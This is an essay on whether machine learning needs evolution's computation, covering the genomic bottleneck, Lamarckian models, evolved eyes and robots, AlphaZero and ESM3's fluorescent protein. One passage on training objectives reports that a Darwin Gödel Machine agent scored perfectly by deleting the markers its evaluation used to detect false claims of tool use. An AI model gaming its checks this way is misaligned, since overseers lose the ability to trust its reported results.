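Some genomes are large enough to list every connection in the brain. The *C. elegans* genome can hold about 2 × 10^8 bits, and a complete list of the worm's neural connections takes fewer than 10^5 (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). The human genome can hold only about 10^9 bits, while a list of the connections in the cortex would take at least 10^15. It therefore has to encode rules for wiring the brain, and experience may fill in much of the detail.

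In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that these rules account for most animal behaviour. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and colts can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrows, and pups raised by another species still dig like their biological parents. A child would have to ask a question every second for a year to get the 10^7 labelled examples that one image-recognition system used. Zador infers that animals learn quickly because evolution has already structured their brains. On this view, training a neural network corresponds partly to evolution and only partly to an animal's own learning.

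Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the "genomic bottleneck" and, much like Baum, suggests that a compact code could make the brain better at new tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested this idea with pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a large network performs the task, and a small "genomic" network generates the large network's connections. The small network receives binary labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

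The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They started each new round from the small network's approximation. The table shows how well the large network performed with the approximated strengths, before any further training. Random guessing would score 10% on either task.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
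|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in the digit network, its accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had captured the pattern of connections and not just the overall range of their strengths.

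The evidence that compression helps with new tasks is mixed. A network that started from the compressed digit network learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. Compressed early layers from the photograph task sped up learning to read house numbers more than uncompressed copies of the same layers did. On the photograph task itself, the compressed network started with higher accuracy, but from there it learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy.

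These experiments show that a small code can specify a competent network, but not that finding such a code takes little computation. Both loops used gradient descent, and the outer loop learned from connections that the inner loop had already trained. A genome would need at least a thousand times more compression than these experiments achieved to specify the human cortex.

### When offspring inherit what their parents learned

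Shuvaev and colleagues' method passes on the results of learning, which animal genomes do not normally do. Inheritance of traits acquired during life is called Lamarckian. Hinton and Nowlan explained why it would be hard for an animal even if cells could deliberately rewrite their DNA. The animal would have to work out which genetic changes would make development produce the brain it had after learning, and development is too complicated for the animal to infer them. A program avoids this problem by copying a network's trained parameters directly.

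*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much inherited learning could speed up adaptation. In each generation of its model, the environment is in one of two states, and only individuals that chose the matching action reproduce. A lineage grows fastest if its members choose each action as often as the matching state occurs. The probability of one state then changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. At that point, one individual in 10,000 already chooses actions with the new optimal probabilities, while the rest still use the old ones.

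Under "Darwinian" adaptation, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the rare adapted lineage spreads. Under "Lamarckian" adaptation, the other individuals also learn, and each generation closes a fixed share of the gap between their behaviour and the optimum. "Agent-directed" adaptation adds a search before the learning step. The agent generates variants that each close a random share of the gap, up to half in this example, and an outside evaluator picks the best. The table shows how many generations each kind of adaptation takes to remove 99% of the growth lost to the change.

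| Kind of adaptation | Share of the gap closed by learning per generation | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | none | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 1% | 223 |
| Lamarckian | 10% | 22 |
| Lamarckian | 90% | 2 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 10% | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, five variants | 10% | 4.1 |

The fall from 223 generations to 22 and then 2 follows almost directly from the assumed strength of learning. Lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so removing 99% of the loss means closing 90% of the gap. This takes about 229 generations if learning closes 1% of the remaining gap each generation, and about 22 if it closes 10%. Weak learning is slower than selection alone here because it reduces the adapted lineage's advantage before that lineage becomes common.

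Lo and Zhao also build in several conditions that favour learning. Behaviour is a single number, and both learning and search always move it in the right direction. There is no mutation, so selection can only spread behaviour that already exists. The figures count generations and leave out the computation needed to generate and test variants. The model explains why inherited learning can be fast when learning works, but we cannot use it to estimate the gain in a search for intelligence.

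Nakashima and Kobayashi (2021), in *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, show how organisms could learn which changes in behaviour raise fitness. In their model, each organism inherits a record of how often its ancestors chose each type of behaviour, and it shifts its own choices toward that record. The record covers only ancestors that left descendants, so successful choices appear in it more often than the ancestors' strategy alone would produce. Suppose organisms choose A and B equally often, but A yields twice as many offspring as B. Over many generations, about two thirds of the choices in a surviving lineage's record will be A. Copying that proportion raises A's share of the next record to about four fifths. Nakashima and Kobayashi prove that such updates follow the gradient of fitness, and in their simulations organisms reached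 the best strategy faster by learning than through random changes. The organisms did not need to sense their environment or communicate.

Human culture also passes on learning without changing genes. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) roughly estimates its speed. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most animals lose the results of all those updates when they die. Pope estimates that human culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do, even if it preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn. This assumes that an update in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, which nobody has measured.

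### Searching for a learning rule

An outer loop can also search for the learning rule itself. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google introduced AutoML-Zero, which evolved short machine learning programs from basic mathematical operations. Starting from empty programs, the search rediscovered gradient descent on small image-recognition tasks, finding simple linear models and later small neural networks trained by backpropagation. But the researchers had divided each program into parts for setting up, predicting and learning, and had supplied vector and matrix operations, which suit neural networks well.

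In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a reinforcement learning rule. Many agents played different games while a second network determined how they updated their predictions and choices. The researchers improved that network by calculating how changes to it would affect the agents' rewards. The best rule found on 57 Atari games outperformed leading human-designed rules on those games and also did well on games that the search had not used. Finding this rule took about 600 million steps of play per game, comparable to three ordinary training runs on each.

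That search was extremely small by evolution's standards, but people chose the games, the rewards, the networks' structure and some of the quantities that the agents had to predict. The outer loop also used gradients instead of random mutation. The result is good evidence that machines can improve on human learning rules with modest computation when they start from human designs, but much weaker evidence that they can find a learning rule from nothing.

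The outer loop can instead keep the learning rule fixed and evolve the network's initial parameters. It scores each network after some training but passes on the parameters the network had before training, so offspring inherit nothing their parents learned. This can favour networks that perform poorly at first but learn quickly. However, the search may take far more computation than it saves. Suppose it trains 100 networks for 100 passes each through the data in each of 4,000 generations, and the resulting initial parameters cut later training from 1,600 passes to 150. The search takes 40 million passes, so it saves computation overall only after about 28,000 later training runs.

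### Whether engineers have to rerun the outer loop

Pope argues that AI development does not need anything like evolution's outer loop. Evolution ran billions of learning steps to make one small change to the genome, then discarded what the brain had learned. Developers instead choose a learning rule and use most of their computation on one large training run. In 2023, Pope doubted that OpenAI had used as much computation to tune GPT-4's design as it used for the final training run. He also cited research on a method that trains networks to learn new tasks quickly. Removing nearly all of the method's inner loop made little difference to performance.

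The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar case in 2021, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He expected people to write the learning algorithm themselves, as they had with earlier machine learning algorithms, and to leave only limited adjustments to automated search. If this is right, most of the computation in the evolution estimate is for a step that engineers can skip.

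The main objection is that evolution gave brains a useful initial structure, or priors, as well as a learning rule. This is why Zador doubts that better learning algorithms alone would explain how animals learn so fast. Raj (2012) takes this argument furthest in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, proposing that an agent can learn efficiently only if it starts with certain pieces of information about its environment, and that it can acquire missing pieces only by slow evolutionary search.

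Raj illustrates the difference with an agent that needs 400 million bits of starting information to learn as much in 25 years as an average person does. He assumes that evolution tests a billion agents per generation and finds 30 correct bits each time. Finding all the starting information then takes 1.7 × 10^17 agent-years. If each agent used 10^15 FLOP/s, that would be about 5 × 10^39 FLOP, compared with 8 × 10^23 for one agent's 25 years of learning. The evolutionary total is fairly close to Cotra's, but this is weak support for either figure because Raj chose his inputs for illustration. Thirty bits per generation is also far more than Worden's limit allows for animals with ordinary numbers of offspring.

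Raj's conclusion rests on principles he proposes but does not prove, and it applies to agents that receive no outside help. An engineer can supply structure from human knowledge, and training data may supply some too. The genome's capacity of 10^9 bits, about 125 megabytes, limits how much inherited structure an engineer would have to replace. But finding that structure could take very little computation or an enormous amount, depending on how much of it people already understand.

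Evolution also supplied drives, such as hunger, fear and curiosity, which determine what an animal finds rewarding and therefore what it learns. An engineer who writes the learning rule directly has to replace these drives with a training objective. In Lo and Zhao's model, if that objective is wrong, learning and search move behaviour toward the wrong target, and testing more variants only gets it there sooner. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect when agents falsely reported using tools. Natural selection can correct a misleading drive because animals that follow it leave fewer descendants. An engineer who does not evolve the learning rule needs another way to find such errors, and the comparison with evolution should include the computation this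 requires.

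## Eyes, bodies and behaviour evolved from scratch on computers

Researchers have produced eyes, walking bodies and expert game players using simulated evolution, learning within a lifetime, or both. All of these projects used far less computation than the 10^41 FLOP of the evolution estimate. But people chose the goal, the parts the search could vary and the physics of the simulated world, and each choice replaced some of the work that evolution had to do.

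### An eye in 364,000 generations

In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated how long natural selection would take to turn a flat patch of light-sensitive cells into a camera eye like a fish's. The patch starts between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. It sinks inward to form a pit, so that light from different directions reaches different cells. The opening then narrows, which sharpens the image but lets in less light. Finally, part of the transparent material inside becomes denser and forms a lens. Every small change along this path lets the eye resolve finer detail.

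Nilsson and Pelger divided the path into steps that each change one measurement, such as a length or a protein density, by 1%. They counted 1,829 steps, which together amount to a change by a factor of 1.01^1829, or about 80 million. To estimate how quickly selection could produce such a change, they used a formula from the genetics of breeding:

change per generation = h² × i × V

Here h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, i is the strength of selection, and V is the typical variation between individuals relative to the average. With h² at 0.5 and both i and V at 0.01, a measurement changes by 0.005% per generation. Solving 1.00005^n = 1.01^1829 for the number of generations, n, gives just under 364,000. For small animals that reproduce once a year, this is less than half a million years.

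*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work is a theoretical model, though popular accounts sometimes call it a simulation. Nilsson and Pelger did not simulate a population. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* presents a tool for varying their assumptions, and its preliminary results support the original estimate.

The model deliberately made some cautious assumptions, including that selection was weak and that measurements changed one after another, although many would change at once in a real population. The number of generations is inversely proportional to each factor in the formula, so selection ten times weaker would take 3.6 million generations, still a short time in the history of animals. Other assumptions made the task easier. The light-sensitive cells, the pigment and the transparent proteins already existed, useful variation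 never ran out, and sharper vision always led to more offspring. The model also contains no brain, so it leaves out how an animal comes to use a better image.

The computation needed for a rerun depends on the number of generations, the population and the computation needed to simulate each life. With 10,000 animals per generation, 364,000 generations contain 3.6 billion lives. Cotra's assumptions imply that a nematode's nervous system performs 10^10 FLOP over its lifetime. At that amount per life, the rerun would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, not counting the simulation of the animals' surroundings.

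### Eyes that evolve together with behaviour

In *What if eye...?* (2025), Tiwary, Young, Nilsson and colleagues added the behaviour that the 1994 model lacked. Their simulated animals, or agents, are spheres that move through a simple world and start with one eye containing a single light receptor. In the outer loop, an evolution strategy varies the eyes of 16 agents per generation, usually for 50 to 100 generations. It uses results from earlier generations to favour combinations of changes that tend to work. In the inner loop, each agent learns to steer, using reinforcement learning for up to a million steps. Offspring inherit the eye design but none of the learned behaviour.

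Agents evolved different eyes for different tasks. In a maze, where they had to move fast without hitting walls, they evolved about seven eyes spread around the body, each with four receptors. When they had to tell food from poison by the pattern on a ball, they evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each.

Tiwary and colleagues then fixed the layout of the forward-facing eyes and let only the optics evolve. At first only pupil size could change, and the pupils shrank almost to pinholes. This gave a sharp but dark and noisy image, and performance levelled off. From generation 30, the agents could also evolve an optical element in front of the receptors. The first elements were random and made vision worse, but focusing lenses appeared after about generation 50 and the pupils widened again. By generation 130 the best agents found food consistently, whereas agents without lenses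 found it only by chance. This comparison is good evidence that a lens removes the trade-off between sharpness and brightness.

It is much weaker evidence about how easily a lens evolves from living tissue. The optical element was a four-by-four grid of numbers that could already bend light, so evolving a lens meant searching over only 18 numbers, including pupil size and refractive index. The researchers also built in left-right symmetry and even spacing between the eyes. Nobody told the digital creatures what an eye should look like, but the reward for the food task rose as an agent approached the food, with a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for touching poison. Lund University's *Researchers create AI animals* nevertheless claims that the creatures received no instructions.

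A run of 100 generations has at most 1.6 billion steps of experience. Even at a billion FLOP per step, a generous figure for such small networks and images, the total would be under 2 × 10^18 FLOP. The team describes the work on its project website, *Artificial Cambrian Intelligence*, as a replay of millions of years of evolution. The simulation replays selection among eye designs, but not the evolution of light-sensitive cells or of the process by which an embryo grows an eye.

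Tiwary and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. A larger network improved performance only if the eyes became sharper too, so an estimate for the eye alone leaves out part of what useful vision requires.

### Bodies that learn to move

In the same year as Nilsson and Pelger's calculation, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures whose bodies and controllers changed together. They evolved to swim, walk and compete for a block. In most later work, evolution changes the body and reinforcement learning trains a controller for it.

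Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, did this on a large scale. The simulated bodies have a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, which allows about 10^18 designs. The program first trains 576 random bodies for five million steps each. It then repeatedly picks four bodies from the population at random, copies the best one with a mutation, such as an extra pair of limbs, trains the offspring from scratch, and removes the oldest body from the population.

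A run trained about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations, using 2 × 10^10 steps of experience in total. It took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors. If each processor performed 10^11 FLOP/s throughout, the run would have used about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The evolved bodies included two-legged, three-legged and four-legged forms, some with arms for pushing a box.

Within ten generations, the best bodies needed half as much practice to reach a fixed standard. Selection was based only on performance at the end of training, so it favoured quick learners without directly rewarding learning speed. Gupta and colleagues call this a Baldwin effect in the body, and link it to the evolution of more stable and energy-efficient bodies. They also trained the best bodies from scratch on eight new tasks. Bodies that had evolved to push a box over rough ground did better on seven of the tasks than those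 that had evolved on flat ground.

Halving the practice saves 2.5 million steps each time someone trains a controller, so it takes about 8,000 later training runs to make up for the 2 × 10^10 steps used in the search. The designers had also narrowed the search to symmetrical bodies with suitable limbs and joints. Even the random starting bodies performed relatively well, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to this choice of design space.

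### A walking robot in ten attempts

In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues replaced evolution with gradient descent. Their robot starts as a soft block with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. A differentiable simulator, one that can work backwards through its physics, calculates how moving or resizing each hole and moving each muscle would change the robot's speed. The program changes all of them at once and runs the simulation again. After ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the first robot walked at half a body length per second.

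The researchers repeated this from 99 other random starts, and ran controls in which the program could change only part of the design:

| What the program could change | Average speed after ten simulations (body lengths per second) |
|---|---|
| Shape and muscles | 0.45 |
| Shape only | 0.31 |
| Muscles only | 0.08 |

Ten random designs produced little or no forward movement. Matthews and colleagues treated this as the result for evolutionary algorithms too, because a population of more than ten would use up the allowed simulations before the first round of selection. The comparison shows how much gradients help when trials are scarce, but not how many trials evolution would need for the same robot. In theory, it might need roughly a few thousand, because the positions and sizes amount to about 320 numbers, and estimating the gradient from random trials could take several hundred simulations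 for each of the nine steps. Earlier evolutionary projects, which designed other robots, tested thousands or even millions of candidates.

The program had no instruction to make legs, but it usually produced two or three by merging holes into gaps between limbs. *Computational synthesis of locomotive soft robots by topology optimization* reports that leg-like structures also formed in another gradient-based design. Matthews and colleagues built their first design in silicone and made it walk by pumping air in and out. It moved farther than an unoptimised robot when tested between rails that kept it straight, on a surface dusted with cornstarch to match the simulated friction.

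The program's search had a different starting point and a different product from evolution's, so Sam Kriegman, who led the project, was wrong to say in Northwestern Engineering's *Instant Evolution* (2023) that the method was "compressing billions of years of evolution into an instant". Evolution began without cells, muscles or nerves, and most of those billions of years passed before there were any animals, whereas the program began with working muscles, a steady rhythm to drive them, and a simulator that measured speed exactly. The robot it designed cannot sense, feed, heal or reproduce, and Northwestern Engineering concedes that it can do little more than shuffle forward.

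Earlier design software is a fairer baseline. In the University of Vermont's *Instant evolution*, the study's senior researcher, Josh Bongard, compared the 30 seconds on a laptop with the two weeks earlier software took on a supercomputer. The running time fell by a factor of about 40,000, on a much slower machine. Even if differences between the robots explain part of the gap, the reduction is large.

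### Robots from 2025 and 2026

Gradients handle gradual changes well, but adding or removing a body part is an abrupt change. In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, Strgar and Kriegman (2025) therefore used gradients for the controller and evolution for the body. They first trained a single controller on more than ten million random bodies, each a cluster of soft cubes that had to move towards a light. Training took 56 minutes on eight graphics processors, after which the average robot covered 70% of the distance to the light.

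Evolution could now test a new body without first training a controller for it. A population of 8,192 bodies reached nearly optimal performance in 100 generations, which took 17 minutes. The run tested about 800,000 new bodies, 200 times as many as Gupta and colleagues trained in a run. Strgar and Kriegman tested the robots on only one task and did not build any of them.

In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built physical robots from designs that a program had found. People designed the basic module, a jointed leg with its own motor, battery and sensors. The program searched for ways to bolt up to five modules together, which allows about 10^11 designs, and trained a controller for each candidate over a million simulated steps. Three of the designs walked outdoors on surfaces like grass, gravel and sand without further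 training.

Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) calls its robots the first evolved robots to set foot outdoors. "Evolved" is a loose description, because the designs were found by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the designs tested so far and uses it to choose the next ones. Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* repeated the older claim in its title for these robots, although their agility owes much to modules designed by people.

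Researchers in this field still use evolution mainly where gradients are hard to use. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that purely evolved controllers typically perform worse than those that learn from gradients. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) still describes a genetic algorithm for the body and reinforcement learning for control as the standard choices.

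### Expert play without human examples

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing against itself. A neural network estimates which moves look promising and who is likely to win. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead and choose a better move than the network would choose alone. After each game, the network is trained to better predict the search's choices and the game's result, which in turn improves the search. The opponent is always about equally strong because it is a copy of the program.

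| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier champion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days | 30 hours |

AlphaZero generated these games on 5,000 specialised chips. If each chip had run at its peak speed of about 9 × 10^13 operations per second, training would have taken about 1.5 × 10^22 operations for chess and 5 × 10^23 for Go. Someone who plays ten games of chess a day for 50 years plays about 180,000 games, and AlphaZero trained on over 200 times as many.

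AlphaZero is direct evidence that a machine can reach expert ability by a different search, without inherited data. It reproduced, and then exceeded, what chess players had worked out over several centuries, and it did not need the eyesight, language or general reasoning that human players start with. But evolution never selected anyone for chess, and AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules, a program that applied them perfectly, and an exact test of who had won.

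A successor, MuZero, planned with a learned model of the game, but it still trained on games that a program ran and scored. Self-play therefore works best where a computer can generate and score experience with little computation. Few activities outside games and mathematics have rules exact enough for this, and an agent that trains in an inaccurate simulator may learn to exploit the errors.

Other researchers have trained agents on large sets of generated tasks to produce broader abilities. In 2021 a DeepMind team built XLand, a three-dimensional world in which a program combines simple goals, such as holding an object or standing near another player, into new games. The final agents each trained for 200 billion steps on about 3.4 million different tasks, which takes about 46 days at the reported rate of 50,000 steps a second. They made progress on nearly all of the new test tasks, including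 hide and seek and capture the flag. In 2023 an agent called AdA solved new tasks in a similar world within minutes, about as quickly as people.

Kinetix, which Michael Matthews and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles. Without extra practice, an agent trained on them could solve some puzzles designed by people, and it learned others faster than an agent trained from scratch. In all these systems, however, every task combines goals, objects and physics that the designers chose. An XLand agent can learn to use a ramp in a game nobody planned, but it will never encounter a task that involves cooking or speech.

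### Why nobody evolves software

Writing software would be a more demanding test, since a general search for programs could in principle find any of these abilities. Yampolskiy reviewed the field in 2018 and found no case of evolution producing a non-trivial program from scratch without human help. He called a program non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" meant that the search did not start from an earlier version of the program, although it could use existing software libraries.

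His most striking example was a system called AI Programmer, which took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and 6,057,200 to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". A beginner could write either program in a minute. Arthur's letter-by-letter search needed only about 90 guesses to find a 23-letter phrase, but it changed the letters directly. AI Programmer had a harder task because it changed the code that printed the letters, and one wrong instruction in a program can spoil everything after it.

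Yampolskiy considered several explanations, including incompetent programmers, environments that are too simple and a flaw in Darwin's theory. He settled on a lack of computing power. He noted that neural networks had also disappointed researchers for decades, until they had more data and faster computers. But he also concluded that working programs are scattered through a vast space with no gradual slope between them. Faster computers would not overcome this isolation, because a search for isolated targets can take exponential time. He reported that longer runs bring diminishing returns, which suggests that isolation is the bigger obstacle.

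No well-known result since 2018 clearly meets all his conditions through mutation and selection alone. AutoML-Zero comes close, but its programs are short and its designers supplied much of the programs' structure. In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev built sorting routines one machine instruction at a time, starting from empty programs. Its routine for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version, and programmers added its results to a standard C++ library. An experienced programmer would probably need more than an hour to match that, but AlphaDev used reinforcement learning and a search like AlphaZero's, not evolution. Systems in which language models propose the mutations evolve much longer programs, but the models learned from human code, so the search does not start from scratch.

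### Why simulated evolution stops producing novelty

Natural evolution has no end point, unlike a search with a fixed goal, which can stop once it succeeds. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to build simulations in which new kinds of organism keep appearing. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copying code, followed by hosts that resisted them, but the major innovations then stopped.

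Mark Bedau and colleagues developed a way to measure this in the 1990s. They added up how long each new component persisted and compared the total with the total for a copy of the system in which selection had no effect. The measure kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they tested.

One proposed cause is that the simulated world runs out of problems. Avida's populations had no more complex function to gain once they could perform EQU, the hardest on the list. *Real-World Robot Evolution* notes that researchers usually evolve robots for one very simple task, such as moving around an empty arena. In nature, every new species is an opportunity or threat for others, which gives them new problems to solve.

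Evolution can also stall when it exhausts what its encoding can describe. In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues introduced POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. A year later they counted how many courses were both new and eventually solved. The count levelled off with the original encoding, which could describe only a few kinds of obstacle, but kept rising throughout the experiment with a more flexible one. This is good evidence that the original encoding had been a bottleneck.

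A third cause is that the population becomes too uniform. Strgar and Kriegman measured this in their robots by counting how many cells differed between pairs of bodies. When they evolved the bodies and trained the shared controller together from the start, the population converged on nearly identical designs and progress stopped in fewer than 180 generations. Similar bodies are easier for a single controller to move, so selection removed the unusual ones. Variety also fell when they used a controller that was already trained and kept it fixed. When they briefly retrained it for the current population in every generation, variety increased even though nothing rewarded variety, so selection doesn't inevitably make a population uniform. The experiment shows how to keep a population varied, but it doesn't show how to produce novelty indefinitely, because every design had to fit into a box of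 144 cells.

Yampolskiy quotes a more general argument that a program must eventually stop finding new solutions because it can produce only a limited amount of complexity. This does not follow, since a very short program can count upwards forever without repeating a number. The limit applies to how much information the output contains beyond the program and its running time, not to how many different things the program can produce.

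That example also shows why novelty is hard to measure, since a counter keeps producing new numbers but soon stops being interesting. In 2024 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used an image-recognition model to measure whether a simulation kept producing pictures unlike its earlier ones. Among the 262,144 simple grid worlds they tested, Conway's Game of Life, long famous for its variety, ranked in the top 5%. The method makes large surveys possible, but it measures only visual novelty, as scored by a model trained on human images, and a simulation can keep producing new-looking pictures without producing any new abilities.

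Simulations may also stall because they are tiny compared with natural evolution. Nobody knows whether a much larger simulation would keep innovating or reach the same plateau with more organisms. POET's results suggest that size alone would not be enough, because the original encoding could describe only certain obstacles, however large the population.

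## Protein models trained on evolution's record

Simulated evolution has to find every solution by testing candidates, whereas a protein language model starts from solutions that natural evolution has already found. Biologists have recorded billions of these natural solutions by sequencing DNA. Researchers have used a protein language model to design a working protein unlike any known one after testing fewer than 200 designs in the laboratory, but the model's training data recorded the results of a far larger search by natural evolution.

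### Learning from sequences that survived

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The order of the amino acids determines how the chain folds and what it does. Proteins that descend from one ancestral protein form a family. Mutations keep changing the family's sequences, but organisms with a badly damaged protein tend to leave fewer descendants, so most of the proteins biologists find still work. A change is therefore probably harmful at a position where nearly every member of the family has the same amino acid, and probably tolerated where members differ.

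Some positions also depend on each other. *How far can you go?* (Kell and Roberts, 2026) gives the example of two oppositely charged amino acids that have to bind to each other. Replacing either one alone makes the protein worse, but replacing both can restore its function.

A protein language model learns such patterns from a fill-in-the-blank task. The training program hides (masks) some amino acids in a sequence, and the model assigns a probability to each possible amino acid at every hidden position. The error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid. Guessing evenly among 20 amino acids gives an error of 3.0, and a probability of 0.9 for the correct one gives 0.1. Backpropagation works at full efficiency on this task, as it does in next-word prediction.

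The trained model can then score a mutation without an experiment. A program masks the position and compares the model's probabilities for the new and original amino acids. If the original gets 0.6 and the new one 0.006, the difference in log probability is −4.6, which suggests that the mutation is harmful. The score can be misleading, since an amino acid may be rare only because the known relatives have not had time to diverge. The score also reflects what helped the organism, which may differ from what an engineer wants.

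### How ESM3 designed a fluorescent protein

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) introduced ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale that handles a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function together. The training data came from 2.78 billion natural proteins. Laboratories have determined the structures of only a small fraction of these, so the researchers added structures predicted by other models. The training data contained 771 billion unique tokens, small units such as one amino acid or a code for the local shape of the chain.

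The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A smaller version, with about 7.7 billion parameters, designed the fluorescent protein. It took 2.47 × 10^22 FLOP to train, according to the supplement to the *Science* paper (Hayes 2025).

Green fluorescent protein (GFP) and its relatives make some jellyfish and corals glow. The protein chain folds into a barrel with a helix through its centre, where three amino acids react to form the part that emits light. A few random mutations often stop the glow. Engineers who modified these proteins had typically changed 5 to 15 of about 238 amino acids, and in rare cases 40 to 50.

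Hayes and colleagues gave the model seven amino acids and the positions in space of 16, all copied from known GFPs, mostly around the light-emitting site. They masked everything else in a chain of 229. The model first generated a structure and then a sequence to fit it. A program then improved the two together, by repeatedly predicting the structure of the current sequence and resampling each amino acid to suit that structure. The first experiment narrowed the candidates in these stages:

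| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Structures generated | 38,000 |
| Structures kept because the light-emitting site had the right shape | 24,000 |
| Sequences generated for those structures | 92,000 |
| Sequences selected for improvement | 320 |
| Designs produced during improvement | 67,000 |
| Designs made in bacteria and tested | 88 |

*Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure* reports that about 17 of the 88 fluoresced. One of them, B8, was 50 times dimmer than natural GFPs and took a week to develop its glow, but it was unusually different from any known fluorescent protein. The researchers therefore started a second experiment from it, generating 6,300 candidates and testing 90. The best, esmGFP, was about as bright as natural GFPs after two days.

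Both experiments also used evolution's record to choose designs, by including in the ranking a score for how closely each sequence matched the pattern of amino acids in 71 natural GFPs. Hayes's supplement shows that this score had a large weight. Generating the designs probably took far less computation than training. If each position took one pass through the model, at two FLOP per parameter for each amino acid in the chain, the total was roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1% of the training computation.

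esmGFP shares 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative, tagRFP, and differs from it at 96 positions. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes this relative as natural, but tagRFP is an engineered variant. The closest natural protein is eqFP578, which shares 53% of its sequence with esmGFP and differs from it at 107 positions.

### What the 500 million years measure

Hayes and colleagues converted this difference into time using one GFP from each of six species of coral and related animals. For each pair of species, they took an earlier study's estimate of the time since their last common ancestor and doubled it, because both lineages had been changing since the split. They plotted the doubled time against the similarity of the two species' GFPs and fitted a straight line that started at zero years for identical sequences. At 58% similarity, the line gives just over 500 million years.

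Because of the doubling, two natural GFPs this different would typically have had a common ancestor about 250 million years ago. The line is also a rough guide, because six species provide only 15 pairs, and the pairs are not independent since they share parts of the same family tree. At a constant loss of 42% per 500 million years, no similarity would remain after about 1.2 billion years, but even unrelated sequences match at about 5% of positions by chance.

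A better line would still not measure how hard it is to find such a protein. Coral GFPs accumulated changes over those years while selection preserved their function, without any selection for being distant from the original sequence. A lineage can drift a long way like this without gaining a new function. The estimate includes neither the number of candidates a search would test nor the computation for each test.

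Hayes and colleagues also point to the number of possible sequences. About 10^189 sequences differ from a given 229-letter protein at exactly 96 positions, and only a tiny fraction of them can work, so blind guessing can't explain the model's success. Evolution doesn't guess blindly either, since it can cover the same distance through a chain of working proteins. ESM3 could skip the intermediate proteins because it had learned from billions of sequences already filtered by selection.

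Publicity for the model claimed more than the paper did. Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3* (2024) said that generating a new GFP would take 500 million years naturally. But evolution has produced many GFPs, and the estimate does not indicate how long the first one took.

The evolutionary biologist Tiffany Taylor objected that the claim covers only individual proteins and leaves out the many stages of selection that produce living things. Live Science's *New glowing molecule, invented by AI, would have taken 500 million years* reports her criticism and also quotes Alex Rives, a co-founder of the company, who said that ESM3 learns fundamental biology and can generate working proteins outside the space that evolution explored. Taylor's and Rives's claims are compatible, because a model can design a protein that evolution never made without reproducing the process that made cells,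 corals and their genomes.

In a Peaceful Science forum thread also titled *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, commenters objected that the design began with GFP's active site. One also found the result unsurprising because some natural proteins diverge much further and keep their function. The first objection matters more for the comparison with evolution, because the prompt supplied the chemistry of light emission and the model had to find a new barrel to hold that known mechanism.

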